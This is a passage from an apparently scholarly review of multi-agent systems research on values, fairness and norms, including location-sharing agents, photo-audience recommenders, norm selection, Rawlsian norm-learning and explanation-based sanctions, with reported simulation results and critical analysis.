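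The decision may still be right, since most people would probably agree that Frank shouldn't broadcast his uncle Harold's whereabouts against Harold's wishes. But they would usually say this is because Harold has asked him not to and has a claim to privacy, and the method doesn't represent that reason separately from the utilities. It also doesn't record whether Frank cares about Harold. Harold's privacy has a weight of 4 because Harold is cautious, and the weight would be the same whether Frank was devoted to him or couldn't stand him.

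### Does Elessar treat people better?

Ajmeri and colleagues tested Elessar in simulated societies based on a survey of 58 university students, 81% of them men. The students imagined themselves in eight situations, including attending a graduation, hiking at night, being stuck in a hurricane, visiting a bar with a fake ID and visiting a drug rehabilitation centre. They were told who was with them and chose to share their location with everyone, friends, companions or nobody. They chose again after reading which values they would promote or demote by sharing.

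The researchers created 580 agents, ten for each student, and linked them as family, friends, co-workers or strangers. At each step the agents moved to a new place and chose how widely to share. The researchers ran the simulation three times for each of four strategies, with 2,000 steps per run. Elessar applied VIKOR to everyone's values. A primary-user strategy considered only the phone's owner, which is roughly how social networks work. A conservative strategy took the most restrictive policy that anyone present preferred, and a majority strategy took the most common one.

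Social experience in these results is the average utility across the society, and worst experience is the lowest utility that anyone received in a single interaction. Fairness is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off users over a period, so higher is better for all three measures. In a society with the same mix of privacy attitudes as the students, the averages were:

| Strategy | Social experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
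|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Primary user only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Conservative | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Compared with the primary-user strategy, Elessar improved the average by about 6% and halved the worst loss. So in these simulations the method protected the people who fared worst, despite what the Times Square example suggests.

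The conservative strategy, which shares as little as possible, performed poorly. People sometimes want others to know where they are. One student, for example, preferred to tell everyone when stuck in a hurricane with family. An assistant that always deferred to the most private person would fail users like this one.

Ajmeri and colleagues then varied the mix of attitudes. In every society they tried, Elessar had the highest fairness and the least bad worst experience. It came second on social experience in a society where most people were casual about privacy, scoring 1.383 to the majority strategy's 1.387. (In their closing discussion, they attribute the majority strategy's win to the privacy-cautious society, but in their results Elessar scored higher there, 1.253 to 1.200.) The tiny difference makes sense because when most people are happy to share, following the majority pleases nearly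 everyone, and protecting the few who object leaves the others slightly worse off. In that privacy-casual society, the worst experience was −0.667 under Elessar and −0.921 under the majority strategy.

Comparison with the majority strategy is the harder test, because the primary-user strategy ignores companions by design. Even so, the results mainly show that the method works when its inputs are right. The researchers set the utilities to match the students' answers and assumed that a user's utility falls as the chosen policy moves away from the one they prefer. They then scored the agents by the same preferences the agents had used to choose, and did not ask the students whether they liked the choices. The 580 agents also represent only 58 people, so even a highly significant difference between strategies is little evidence of how well the method would work for older users or people outside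 a university.

Outside a simulation, the agent would also have to learn Harold's weights. If it simply asked, a companion could get their way by exaggerating. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones, and suggest sanctions and guilt as possible remedies.

### Photographs with several owners

When several people appear in a photograph, the uploader usually decides who can see it, and the others can only untag themselves or complain afterwards. *ELVIRA* (Mosca and Such, 2021) gives each person an agent. The agents pool their users' preferences, and the uploader's agent recommends an audience for the photograph.

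The candidates are each person's preferred audience, plus one compromise that is nobody's first choice. A preferred audience specifies how many links away a viewer can be in the social network and how close the relationship must be at each link. Each agent gives every candidate two scores.

The first score is the user's utility. It rises when people the user wants to reach can see the photograph and falls when they can't. Unwanted viewers raise the score if the user would rather share too widely than too narrowly, and lower it if the user prefers the reverse. Viewers close to the user count for more.

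The second score measures how well the audience fits the user's values. ELVIRA uses Schwartz's four groups of values and gives each a specific meaning. Openness to change means accepting a compromise that differs from everyone's first choice, and conservation means choosing the most private option. Self-transcendence means adopting somebody else's choice, and self-enhancement means getting one's own way. The user ranks the four, which are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points from highest to lowest. The agent adds a value's points if the audience promotes that value and subtracts them if the audience demotes it.

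The agent multiplies the two scores, and the uploader's agent adds up the results for all the users. It then tests each candidate audience against three objections: that another audience has a higher total, that another has the same total but fits people's values better, or that one of the other users would refuse. The last objection has little force, because the design assumes that people will accept whichever audience has the highest total. In practice, the uploader's agent chooses the audience with the highest total and uses people's values to break ties.

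If an audience lowered a user's utility and also went against the user's values, the original version of ELVIRA multiplied the two negative scores and wrongly got a positive one. A later version keeps the result negative.

In Mosca and Such's example, Kay uploads a photograph of three friends and wants the widest audience. Dan wants a narrower one, and Zoe wants the narrowest. ELVIRA recommends Zoe's choice and explains to Kay that the wider audience would not preserve everyone's privacy or make the others happy.

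ELVIRA comes closer than Elessar to representing how much its user cares about other people. Kay's agent adds 4 points for adopting a friend's choice because Kay ranks self-transcendence first, while Dan's adds only 1 because Dan ranks it last. But Kay's agent adds the same 4 points whether the friend has a mild preference or could lose a job over the photograph, although the friend's own score may reflect the difference. ELVIRA also has no equivalent of R. It adds up everyone's scores, so a large enough gain for two people can outweigh a serious loss for the third.

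Mosca and Such compared ELVIRA with three simpler rules: maximise utility, maximise the fit with values, or let the uploader decide, as on Facebook. They simulated 500 conflicts on each of three real portions of the Facebook network. The utility rule produced the most utility but fit values poorly, while the values rule fit values best but produced little utility. ELVIRA came second on both measures. This is to be expected of a rule that combines the two, so the evidence from people is more interesting.

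In a study with 233 participants, each person took the part of someone in six photographs and rated how likely they would be to accept the recommended audience. Participants rated ELVIRA's recommendations as more acceptable than the utility rule's recommendations or the uploader's choice, though the differences were fairly small. Overall, ELVIRA did not differ significantly from the rule that considered only values. A larger version of the study, with 335 participants, had the same outcome. So people responded well to recommendations that took values into account, but the study provides little evidence that adding utility improved them further.

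Participants were also more satisfied with ELVIRA's output than with that of any other rule. This was probably more because of its explanations than its decisions, since the other rules gave recommendations without tailored explanations. The other people in the photographs were fictional, and the program generated their preferences at random, so participants were not making concessions to real friends.

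### Where the weights come from

All of these methods require information about people's values before a conflict arises. Elessar requires a weight for each value in each context. ELVIRA uses a single ranking from a standard 21-item questionnaire, on the assumption that people's values stay fairly stable through life. This saves effort, but the ranking can't reflect that a user is relaxed about holiday photographs and strict about photographs of children. Kayal and colleagues found that their predictions were about as good when they replaced a user's own rating of a commitment with the average rating from all participants, so an app might need to ask users only about their general values.

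*Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (2023) describes a different approach, in which the agent asks the user only when it detects a dilemma and learns from the answer how to settle similar cases. Users express preferences between actions instead of assigning weights to values, because the paper considers weights hard to understand and insensitive to context. Frank would choose between telling everyone and telling only Grace while Harold is standing there, which is surely easier than deciding whether his recognition is worth half as much as his uncle's privacy. Slovic's experiments suggest, however, that the way the agent poses the choice could affect the answer it learns. Since Frank answers the question, he would also decide how much Harold's privacy counts.

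## How do values and fairness shape the norms a society adopts?

Elessar decides one case at a time, such as who can see Frank's location while his uncle Harold is beside him. A society can instead adopt a norm, such as a ban on revealing a companion's location without asking. That norm will apply to people whose preferences nobody collected, and it must be compatible with every other norm in force. Some researchers model an authority that selects the norms, while others let norms emerge from what agents learn and try to make that learning fair.

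### Choosing rules for a border

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, imagine a regulator with a list of candidate norms, a limited budget and some knowledge of what the society values. Each norm consists of an obligation, permission or prohibition, the people it addresses and an action. Their example has five candidate norms for an airport border:

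- n1: all passengers may cross, with no formalities.
- n2: all passengers must register their passports.
- n3: all passengers must fill in a form.
- n4: local passengers must fill in the form.
- n5: visitors must fill in the form.

Two norms are exclusive if they can't both apply, as with n1 and either n2 or n3. Two norms are substitutable if either would serve the same purpose, as with n2 and n3, since the form asks for passport details. One norm generalises another if it covers the same action for a wider group, as n3 does for n4 and n5. The regulator can't adopt two exclusive norms, two substitutable norms, or a general norm together with one of its special cases. It also can't adopt all the special cases at once, because together they amount to the general norm.

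The society's values form a partial order, so the regulator can rank some values and leave others uncompared. The program converts this order into numbers by giving each value a utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the values immediately below it plus a random amount between 0 and 1. The random amount prevents ties, but it also randomly determines which of two uncompared values counts for more. Each norm has a score from −1 to 1 for how far it demotes or promotes each value. Its value support is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the corresponding value's utility.

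The program then searches for the permitted set of norms, within the budget, that maximises this total:

(w₁ × representation) + (w₂ × share of budget left) + (w₃ × value support)

Representation measures how many of the candidate norms the set covers, directly or through a more general norm. The regulator chooses the three weights, which add up to 1. Each norm has a variable that equals 1 if the regulator adopts it and 0 otherwise. For every forbidden pair, a constraint prevents the two variables from adding up to more than 1.

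In the border example, the society prefers free movement to safety, and norms are judged only by value support. Norm n1 scores 1 for free movement and −1 for safety, while the other four score the reverse. Serramia and colleagues report two equally good answers, n1 with n4 and n1 with n5, but these follow only if the program ignores the negative scores. When they are included, every form or passport rule loses more in free movement than it gains in safety, so n1 alone is best. The reported answers are also odd as policy, since they let everyone cross without formalities yet require one group to fill in a form. The method gives no basis for choosing whether that group should be locals or visitors.

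A person could check every combination of five norms, but not of thousands. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as the list grows, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The proof starts from a problem known to be hard, finding the largest set of points in a network with no two joined by a line. It turns each point into a norm and each line into an exclusivity relation, gives every norm the same cost and importance, and sets a budget that covers them all. A method that always found the largest compatible set of norms quickly would therefore also solve the network problem quickly.

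Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Serramia and colleagues measured how long a standard solver took on 27,000 problems with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 norms, all without values. The hardest settings took an average of 1.6, 7 and 280 seconds, respectively. Problems were easier when they had many generalisations relative to exclusive pairs, because adopting a general norm rules out every norm beneath it. In further tests with 5,000 norms, the median time was 199 seconds without values and between 191 and 227 seconds with them. A solver could therefore handle the 1,411 proposals that citizens had made on a French lawmaking website by November 2017, provided someone had already worked out how the proposals were related and which values each one promoted. The experiments did not simulate a society, so they do not show whether people would live better under the chosen norms.

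### When minor rules outvote a preferred value

Two years later, three members of the same team found a fault in the method. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) uses the example of a border with seven candidate norms. One permits free crossing and now excludes all the others. The other six promote safety: show an ID card, show a passport, pass a security check, and fill in a customs form, which can apply to everyone, to foreigners or to locals. Leaving the random amounts aside, free movement is worth 2 and safety 1, so a passport check, a security check and a form for everyone together score 3 and beat free crossing, even though the society prefers free movement.

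The program ranks the norms by the values they promote, starting with the most preferred value, instead of adding those values up. It compares sets of norms by how many top-ranked norms each contains, and uses the next rank only to break a tie. It gives each norm a weight larger than the combined weight of all lower-ranked norms, so that an ordinary solver can make this comparison. Free crossing gets a weight of 7 and each safety norm gets 1, so the program chooses free crossing.

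One drawback of the ranking is that a slight preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. A society that only slightly prefers free movement to safety loses every safety check. If it values the two equally, the program picks the larger set of norms, which means the three for safety rather than the one for free movement. Whoever drafts the list could exploit this by proposing more norms for a value they favour.

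The ranking also doesn't account for who bears a burden. When safety comes first, Serramia and colleagues report two best answers, and both include the customs form for everyone. But under their rules, a form for foreigners alone would rank equally well, because it also counts as one norm that promotes safety.

### How far does a norm promote a value?

Both versions take the link between norms and values as given. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, derive it from judgements about actions. For each value, someone rates how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and how praiseworthy it is to skip it, both from −1 to 1. An obligation then promotes the value by half the difference:

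promotion = (rating for performing − rating for skipping) / 2

A prohibition gets the obligation's number with the opposite sign. A permission gets a fraction of the obligation's number, and the regulator chooses the fraction. The separate rating for skipping an action is useful because failing to do a good thing isn't always bad. For example, when agents come across litter as they walk, clearing it from their path scores 0.8 for civility, but leaving it scores 0 because the litter belongs to someone else. An obligation to clear it therefore promotes civility by only 0.4.

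The society in the example puts civility above timeliness, so civility counts double. Permissions count in full here.

| Candidate norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must clear litter in one's path | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Must clear all litter one sees | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| May kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The three norms either conflict or overlap, so the regulator can adopt only one, and the modest obligation wins.

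Serramia and colleagues then applied the method to the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey, to recommend whether Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should permit justified divorce and adoption by same-sex couples. They used two values, weighting religion by the share of respondents who called it important in their lives (31% in Sweden, 72% in Albania and 22% in the Czech Republic) and giving permissiveness the remaining weight. They judged adoption under religion by the religious respondents' average agreement that same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples, and under permissiveness by the other respondents' average. The method recommended permitting both practices in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. Permitting adoption scored 0.56 in Sweden, −0.62 in Albania and only 0.07 in the Czech Republic.

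In this case study, the values don't affect the result. The groups' average answers, weighted by each group's share of the sample, add up to the average answer of the whole sample, so a regulator could have averaged the survey answers without considering values. The result also shows what can go wrong when a society bases its norms on its members' opinions. In Albania, the couples who would lose the chance to adopt are too few to have much effect on the average.

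Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that the method is utilitarian and assumes someone already knows the society's values and has a list of candidate norms. Other work studies how to obtain the values, including *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026).

### Learning norms that help the worst-off

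Without a regulator, norms can emerge from the behaviour that agents learn, and selfish agents may settle on norms that exploit the weak. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, try to prevent this with a design called RAWL·E. Its agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. An ethics module compares the lowest well-being of anyone in the society before and after the agent acts, and adjusts the reward:

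adjusted reward = reward from the environment + F

F is 0.4 if the lowest well-being rises, 0 if it stays the same and −0.4 if it falls. Elsewhere, the paper describes a stricter standard, in which the penalty applies when the agent passes up an action that would have raised the minimum. Woodgate and colleagues compare the bonus to happiness from helping and the penalty to guilt. Like Elessar, the design draws on Rawls's maximin principle, but it tracks the worst-off person rather than the largest single loss.

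The agents forage for berries in societies of four. In one scenario, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the other, each agent has an allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others. Agents can eat a berry, carry it or throw it to another agent. An agent's well-being is an estimate of how long it can survive on its health and the berries it carries. A separate module records how each agent tends to behave in different circumstances, and a behaviour becomes a norm when 90% of agents share it.

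Both kinds of society developed norms of throwing berries, but RAWL·E agents followed them more often. One such norm was to throw a berry when in good health, with a fair supply and a neighbour who was doing badly. The averages over 2,000 runs were as follows, with inequality on the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is the most unequal distribution possible:

| Measure | Allotments, ordinary agents | Allotments, RAWL·E | Tall and short, ordinary agents | Tall and short, RAWL·E |
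|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
| Fewest berries eaten | 3.79 | 4.50 | 3.62 | 3.98 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 16.52 | 16.96 |

The well-being of the worst-off rose substantially, and in the allotments inequality in well-being halved while total well-being rose. So fairness didn't make the society as a whole worse off. The differences in the fewest berries any agent ate and in the total eaten weren't statistically significant in either scenario. Since well-being includes berries in the bag, some of the improvement may be food that agents held but didn't eat.

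It's less clear that maximin alone produced these results. Ordinary agents earned 1 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. To stop RAWL·E agents collecting more reward overall, Woodgate and colleagues cut their reward for eating to 0.8 and cut the reward for finding berries by the same amount. A throw that helps the worst-off agent then earns 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, more than the 0.8 for a meal that leaves the minimum unchanged. If eating still earned 1, the meal would have earned more at that moment. A third society with the lower rewards but no ethics module would show how much the cut contributed.

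The published settings also can't be exactly those that produced the results. An agent starts with 5 units of health and loses 0.01 per step, so none could starve within the 50-step limit. A run ends early only when every agent has died, yet the average allotment run ended after about 47 steps with ordinary agents and 48 with RAWL·E agents.

A large enough reward for selfishness would outweigh a bonus of 0.4. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) raises this as a general weakness of some designs, which don't guarantee that moral principles will hold when breaking them brings a much larger reward. Woodgate and colleagues suggest adding explicit bans on the worst outcomes. There is also a philosophical question about whether an agent that learns to help because it is rewarded for helping is acting morally at all. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*,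 Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) look to philosophy for clearer criteria.

### Combining several principles

Maximin is only one theory of fairness, and relying on any single theory can lead to strange recommendations. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, therefore combine several in a design called PriENE. The ordinary reward represents egoism. PriENE also checks whether each action raised total well-being (utilitarianism), raised the lowest well-being (maximin), and reduced people's distances from the average (egalitarianism). Each check produces a positive, neutral or negative sanction, and the agent adds the mean of the three to its reward.

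Suppose an action raises the total, does not affect the worst-off, and increases inequality. The principles return a plus, a zero and a minus, so the sanction is zero. Because each principle captures only the direction of the change, a trivial rise in inequality cancels out a huge gain in the total.

In the test scenario, each agent could collect berries of only one colour, and some colours were more plentiful than others. Woodgate and Ajmeri ran 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps for each type of society and measured the berries agents accumulated.

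| Measure | Egoist | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | PriENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Fewest berries | 2.06 | 1.96 | 2.09 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Most berries | 35.48 | 42.90 | 37.95 | 29.28 | 35.00 |
| Total berries | 69.12 | 77.14 | 79.51 | 65.82 | 78.64 |
| Steps survived | 95.08 | 100.55 | 106.20 | 94.83 | 106.85 |

PriENE came first or second on every measure except the most berries held by one agent, which is a good result for a compromise. Following a single principle didn't always achieve that principle's goal. Maximin left the worst-off barely better off than egoism did (2.09 berries against 2.06), but it produced the highest total, ahead of utilitarianism. The egalitarian society did most for the worst-off and had the lowest total.

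These are preliminary averages without significance tests, so PriENE's lead over egalitarianism on inequality (0.37 to 0.38) means little. The broader pattern, however, shows that an agent programmed with a principle doesn't necessarily produce a society that satisfies it. Each agent reacts to the immediate effect of one action, while the measures describe what has built up by the end.

### When values and norms drift apart

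A norm that suits a society today may not suit it in ten years. The 2026 proposal by Ajmeri and colleagues concerns how to keep the two in step. They consider systems of people and organisations whose software agents act for them, and say that such a system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms align with its members' values. They distinguish six kinds of misalignment:

| What conflicts | Example |
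|---|---|
| A person's action and their own values | Someone gets vaccinated against their religious principles |
| A person's action and a norm | Someone goes without a mask in a pandemic |
| A person's values and a norm | Vaccination is mandatory for someone who objects to it |
| A person's values and society's values | A lung patient works among people who don't wear masks |
| A norm and society's values | A vaccination rule outlasts the pandemic |
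| A norm and society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

Two processes could reduce the misalignment. In norm revision, the organisation changes its rules, for example by adjusting a condition or a penalty. In value reflection, a person reconsiders the ranking or strength of their values, or notices a preference they hadn't been aware of. Ajmeri and colleagues want both. An organisation whose members never reconsidered their values might keep revising its norms to meet every passing demand, or need increasingly rigid rules. Norms also have to change quickly enough to stay relevant but slowly enough for people to coordinate. There may be tipping points at which a shift in values makes many people abandon a norm at once, or a successful norm permanently changes what people value.

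Ajmeri and colleagues set out a research agenda with six open challenges, beginning with a common way to represent norms and values, but offer no algorithm, simulation or data. Value reflection would need particular care, because software that prompts people to reconsider their values whenever those values clash with the rules could easily become a way to make people obey. They do call for reflection that keeps people in charge and preserves their autonomy.

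Equilibrium also isn't the same as fairness. If the Albanian survey answers reflect the country's values, a ban on adoption by same-sex couples would align norms with majority values. Ajmeri and colleagues want measures that account for minority values, and they note that some disobedience can be healthy, but they don't say when a minority's claim should prevail. Their list includes the lung patient, but not how much the patient's colleagues care about the patient's lungs.

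### A rule for everyone or a fact about someone

In code, a fairness principle and a social preference can look identical. Both make an agent's reward depend on what happens to other people. The difference lies in where the number comes from and what would show it to be wrong. Woodgate and colleagues gave every RAWL·E agent the same 0.4 because they think the worst-off should have priority, and a survey showing that most people feel otherwise wouldn't refute them. A social preference describes a particular person, so the number is wrong if that person cares more or less than it implies. (Some people personally dislike unequal outcomes, and for them a concern with fairness is itself a social preference.)

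Woodgate and colleagues favour principles, arguing that what people prefer doesn't establish what they ought to do. They list Fleur, the design centred on concern for others, among the approaches that appeal to preferences. If people care little about strangers, agents that copy them may settle on norms that neglect strangers. A principle also protects everyone alike. Elliot, the healthy man in the mask example, would be equally safe whether he met a caring Felix or an indifferent one. An agent with a principle can also justify its decisions, an advantage Woodgate (2025) emphasises in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*.

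The argument about "ought" is sound, but it applies only to designers who claim that the resulting norms are right. Someone who simulates a town to predict whether its residents will wear masks needs to know how much they actually care about one another. A simulation in which every agent follows maximin would give the wrong forecast for almost any real town. Woodgate and Ajmeri haven't yet tested societies whose members follow different principles.

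There is also a case for considering social preferences when an agent acts for a particular user. Woodgate concedes that building one moral doctrine into AI may impose it on people who reasonably reject it, and plans to study how agents can take stakeholders' beliefs and preferences into account. Maximin can even lead an agent to be less generous than its user, because a RAWL·E agent earns no bonus for helping the second-worst-off person, who might be the user's closest friend. Designers who rely on a principle must still choose which one, since different principles distribute the berries quite differently in the PriENE results.

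A designer could use both people's preferences and ethical principles. Woodgate (2023), in *Ethical Principles for Reasoning about Value Preferences*, proposes applying ethical principles to dilemmas in which stakeholders' preferences conflict. This works well when each person's preferences concern only their own life. But if Felix also wants Elliot to be healthy, a principle that adds up or compares everyone's satisfaction will count Elliot's health twice, once for Elliot and once for Felix. The designer then has to decide whether Elliot should get extra protection because Felix is fond of him.

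## How do other people's reactions enter an agent's decision?

Felix might wear a mask only because Elliot would scowl if he didn't. Elliot could also warn Felix that someone will report him, or ask why he isn't wearing a mask and accept the answer. Researchers have built all of these reactions into normative agents, and the agents usually comply with norms more as a result. The test of whether Felix or these agents care about others is what they would do if nobody could react.

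### Explaining a breach

In many simulations, agents punish every norm violation they see, whatever the reason for it. In *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018), offenders can explain themselves. Suppose Alice's phone rings in a meeting and she takes the call. Her colleagues disapprove, and she explains that the caller was her sick father. In this design, called Poros, each colleague's agent then works out whether it would have let the phone ring in those circumstances, and approves if so. The colleagues also learn that the norm of ignoring calls in meetings doesn't apply to urgent ones.

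The simulation has 250 or 1,000 agents, which phone one another as they move between homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room. Each place has a norm for answering calls and so does each type of relationship, so norms can clash, as when a relative phones someone in the library. Fixed agents follow the norms they start with and toss a coin when two clash. Sanctioning agents learn from how others have reacted. Poros agents do too, but they also tell the people nearby who is calling and how urgent it is, and tell the caller where they are and who is with them. In a large, densely connected society that weighted everyone's payoffs equally, the results after learning were:

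| Agents | Social experience | Share who saw the act as compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.56 | 52.7% |
| Sanctioning | 1.21 | 63.5% |
| Poros | 2.19 | 83.2% |

Smaller and sparser societies produced almost the same figures. Explanations clearly reduced disapproval, but social experience rose partly because of how it was scored. Suppose Alice answers her father's urgent call beside one colleague. She and her father each gain 1. In the baseline societies the colleague loses 1, so the total is 1. In a Poros society the colleague gains 1 if he would have answered too, so the total is 3 for the same call. (Ajmeri and colleagues describe social experience as an average, but no single payoff exceeds 1, so 2.19 must be some kind of total.) People probably do mind an interruption less when they know the reason for it, but the researchers assumed this rather than discovering it through the simulation.

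Poros agents weigh other people's payoffs, and Ajmeri and colleagues varied the weights. In a "selfish" society, where agents gave their own payoffs a very large weight, Poros scored 2.13, about the same as with equal weights. In a "considerate" society, where agents gave their neighbours' payoffs more weight than their own, it scored −0.14, and the share who saw acts as compliant fell to 48.4%. Considerate agents silenced calls they should have answered. On the baseline payoffs, if Alice and her father each have a weight of 1, her agent ignores his urgent call once the colleague's weight exceeds 1.75.

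This is weak evidence against concern for others, because the considerate agents favoured the people in the room at the caller's expense. Each society's social experience score also uses that society's own weights, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. And every agent in a society had the same attitude, so the weight describes the whole society rather than an individual.

A Poros agent would still count the caller's wish to get through even if its neighbours couldn't react. But a neighbour's payoff depends on whether the agent did what the neighbour would have done, so the agent is counting the neighbour's approval. Noise does not separately lower that payoff.

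### Anger in a queue

In Noe, the design that treats a look of disdain as a sanction, an agent checks the emotions others are expressing before it acts. It estimates the result of each available action and, if a norm applies, multiplies that estimate by an amplifier that depends on those emotions, so others' anger makes a bad outcome look worse. After acting, the agent feels better if it complied and worse if it didn't, and onlookers respond with approval or anger. Noe represents each emotion as a positive or negative number that fades after two steps.

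Tzeng and colleagues tested this with 400 agents that need food from a shop serving eight customers at a time. An agent's health falls by 1 point per step from a maximum of 100, and it dies at zero. Outside the shop it can wait its turn or push in. The comparison societies were one in which agents always queued, one without sanctions, and one in which agents learned from plain sanctions without emotions. The averages over ten runs were:

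| Society | Norm followed | Deaths | Health of survivors | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obedient | Always | 55.3 | 79.3 | 8.95 |
| No sanctions | 22% | 81.6 | 79.5 | 5.45 |
| Plain sanctions | 88% | 169.3 | 86.3 | 2.55 |
| Noe | 99% | 54.0 | 79.0 | 8.95 |

Twice as many agents died under plain sanctions as under anarchy. Agents that learned early on to queue starved behind those still pushing in. The society took about 1,500 steps to settle, compared with about 100 for Noe agents. The short waits under plain sanctions probably reflect how few customers were left, so they are not evidence of success.

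It's harder to say how much of this was due to the emotions. Noe agents also considered the possible consequences of their choices, including starvation, which the agents with plain sanctions did not. Testing a society with this foresight but no emotions would separate the two effects. Noe's results are also almost identical to those of the obedient society. With emotions, agents that could break the rule behaved much like agents that couldn't, which is useful if the rule is good.

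A Noe agent loses 500 points if it dies and gains or loses 1 for compliance and the emotions that go with it. It loses nothing when someone else dies. The anger isn't about harm either, because onlookers judge only whether the agent broke the norm. Pushing in front of a starving customer therefore breaks the rule no more seriously than pushing in front of a healthy one. Noe agents do feel something like guilt, but it is guilt about the rule. (Later work uses emotions to adjust how much weight an agent gives to other people.)

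### Warnings and cold looks

Reactions can also carry information about what will happen next time. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh illustrate this in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024) with Becka, who goes to a café with COVID-19 symptoms. Alice reports her and the authorities quarantine her, which is a sanction. Charlie tells her that she will end up in quarantine if she goes out like this, which is a message. David is cold towards her, and she has to guess why. They call this a hint, and their framework, Nest, is designed to let agents learn from such hints.

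Nest treats a hint as a forecast of punishment. The agent uses reinforcement learning, and the forecast adds an extra amount, F, to its reward:

F = (γ × κ × sanction expected after the next action) − sanction expected after the current one

Here γ is the discount factor and κ is the probability that the sanction will follow. Tzeng and colleagues set κ at 0.5 for a message and 0.3 for a hint, because a hint is easier to misread. Onlookers also learn from these exchanges.

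The simulation had 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start, which could stay at home or visit a park, a café or a vaccination clinic. The norm prohibited infected agents from visiting any of the three public places. In every society with reactions, the total chance of receiving one was 38%, so that no society got more information than another. One society used this entirely for forced quarantine, while the others split it between quarantine (20%) and something softer (18%). The results, averaged over 20 runs, were:

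| Reactions | Died | Vaccinated | Infected agents at home | Goal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 82.4% | 61% | 0.19 |
| Quarantine only | 19.8% | 36.7% | 96% | 0.26 |
| Quarantine and emotions | 29.1% | 32.7% | 95% | 0.23 |
| Quarantine and messages | 20.8% | 35.3% | 95% | 0.26 |
| Quarantine and hints (Nest) | 2.1% | 93.6% | 99% | 0.31 |

Nest did far better than the rest, but quarantine alone was enough to establish the norm of staying at home when infected. The societies differed more in vaccination, which no norm required. Agents vaccinated readily when nobody reacted to them, but much less in three of the four societies with reactions, possibly because the clinic counted as a public place and agents mistook one healthy agent in five for a sick one, so going to get vaccinated could end in quarantine. Tzeng and colleagues say Nest agents learned that vaccination maximised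 their payoff, but don't explain why agents learned this from hints and not from messages.

The comparison with messages is confounded because Nest agents also felt guilt or pleasure, while the agents that received messages did not. The emotion society differs from Nest only in lacking the forecast. Neither emotions nor forecasts did better than quarantine alone, but together they cut deaths to about 2%. This interaction is surprisingly large, and I'd want to see it in a second scenario before relying on it.

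Tzeng and colleagues state that Nest agents maximise their personal payoff. Becka's agent loses 2 points if she dies, 1 if she goes into quarantine and 0.5 for violating the norm, but infecting someone does not in itself lose it any points. Even Charlie's message is about what will happen to Becka. He is worried about his own safety, but he doesn't tell her what an infection would do to him.

### Choosing what to reveal

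Poros agents always reveal their circumstances, even though the design is meant to protect privacy. For example, Alice might not want everyone in the meeting to know that her father is ill. Exanna, the framework in which agents weigh health against freedom, lets an agent choose what to disclose.

The agent learns if-then rules, such as "if there is no risk of infection and I am with a colleague, don't wear a mask". To explain an act, it collects the rules that support the act and removes any private detail unrelated to its own values or the listener's. Bella, for instance, avoids masks because they give her eczema. If she is talking to a colleague who cares about health, she can say that the office is safe and leave out the eczema. The listener adds this information to what it already believes, decides what it would have done, and accepts the explanation if the two decisions match.

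Tzeng and colleagues compared Exanna with societies that shared everything or shared complete rules. Each society had 200 agents, half of which valued only freedom and half only health. An agent's social experience is the payoff from its own act plus the feedback it receives.

| Measure | Share everything | Share rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Social experience | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
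| Private information withheld | 0% | Almost 0% | 25% |
| Departure from own goal | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The most useful result is that Exanna agents withheld a quarter of their private information without making their explanations less acceptable. Social experience also improved, but more because agents gave way when their explanations failed than because the explanations persuaded people. Exanna agents initially received more disapproval than the others, and the freedom-loving ones responded by giving up their own goals more often. Their payoff from their own acts fell from 0.96 to 0.94, while the feedback they received improved from about −0.37 to −0.28. Feedback to the health-minded agents also improved, from slightly negative to 0.02. One norm that emerged only in Exanna was that agents who would rather not wear a mask wear one with colleagues at the office, whatever those colleagues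 value.

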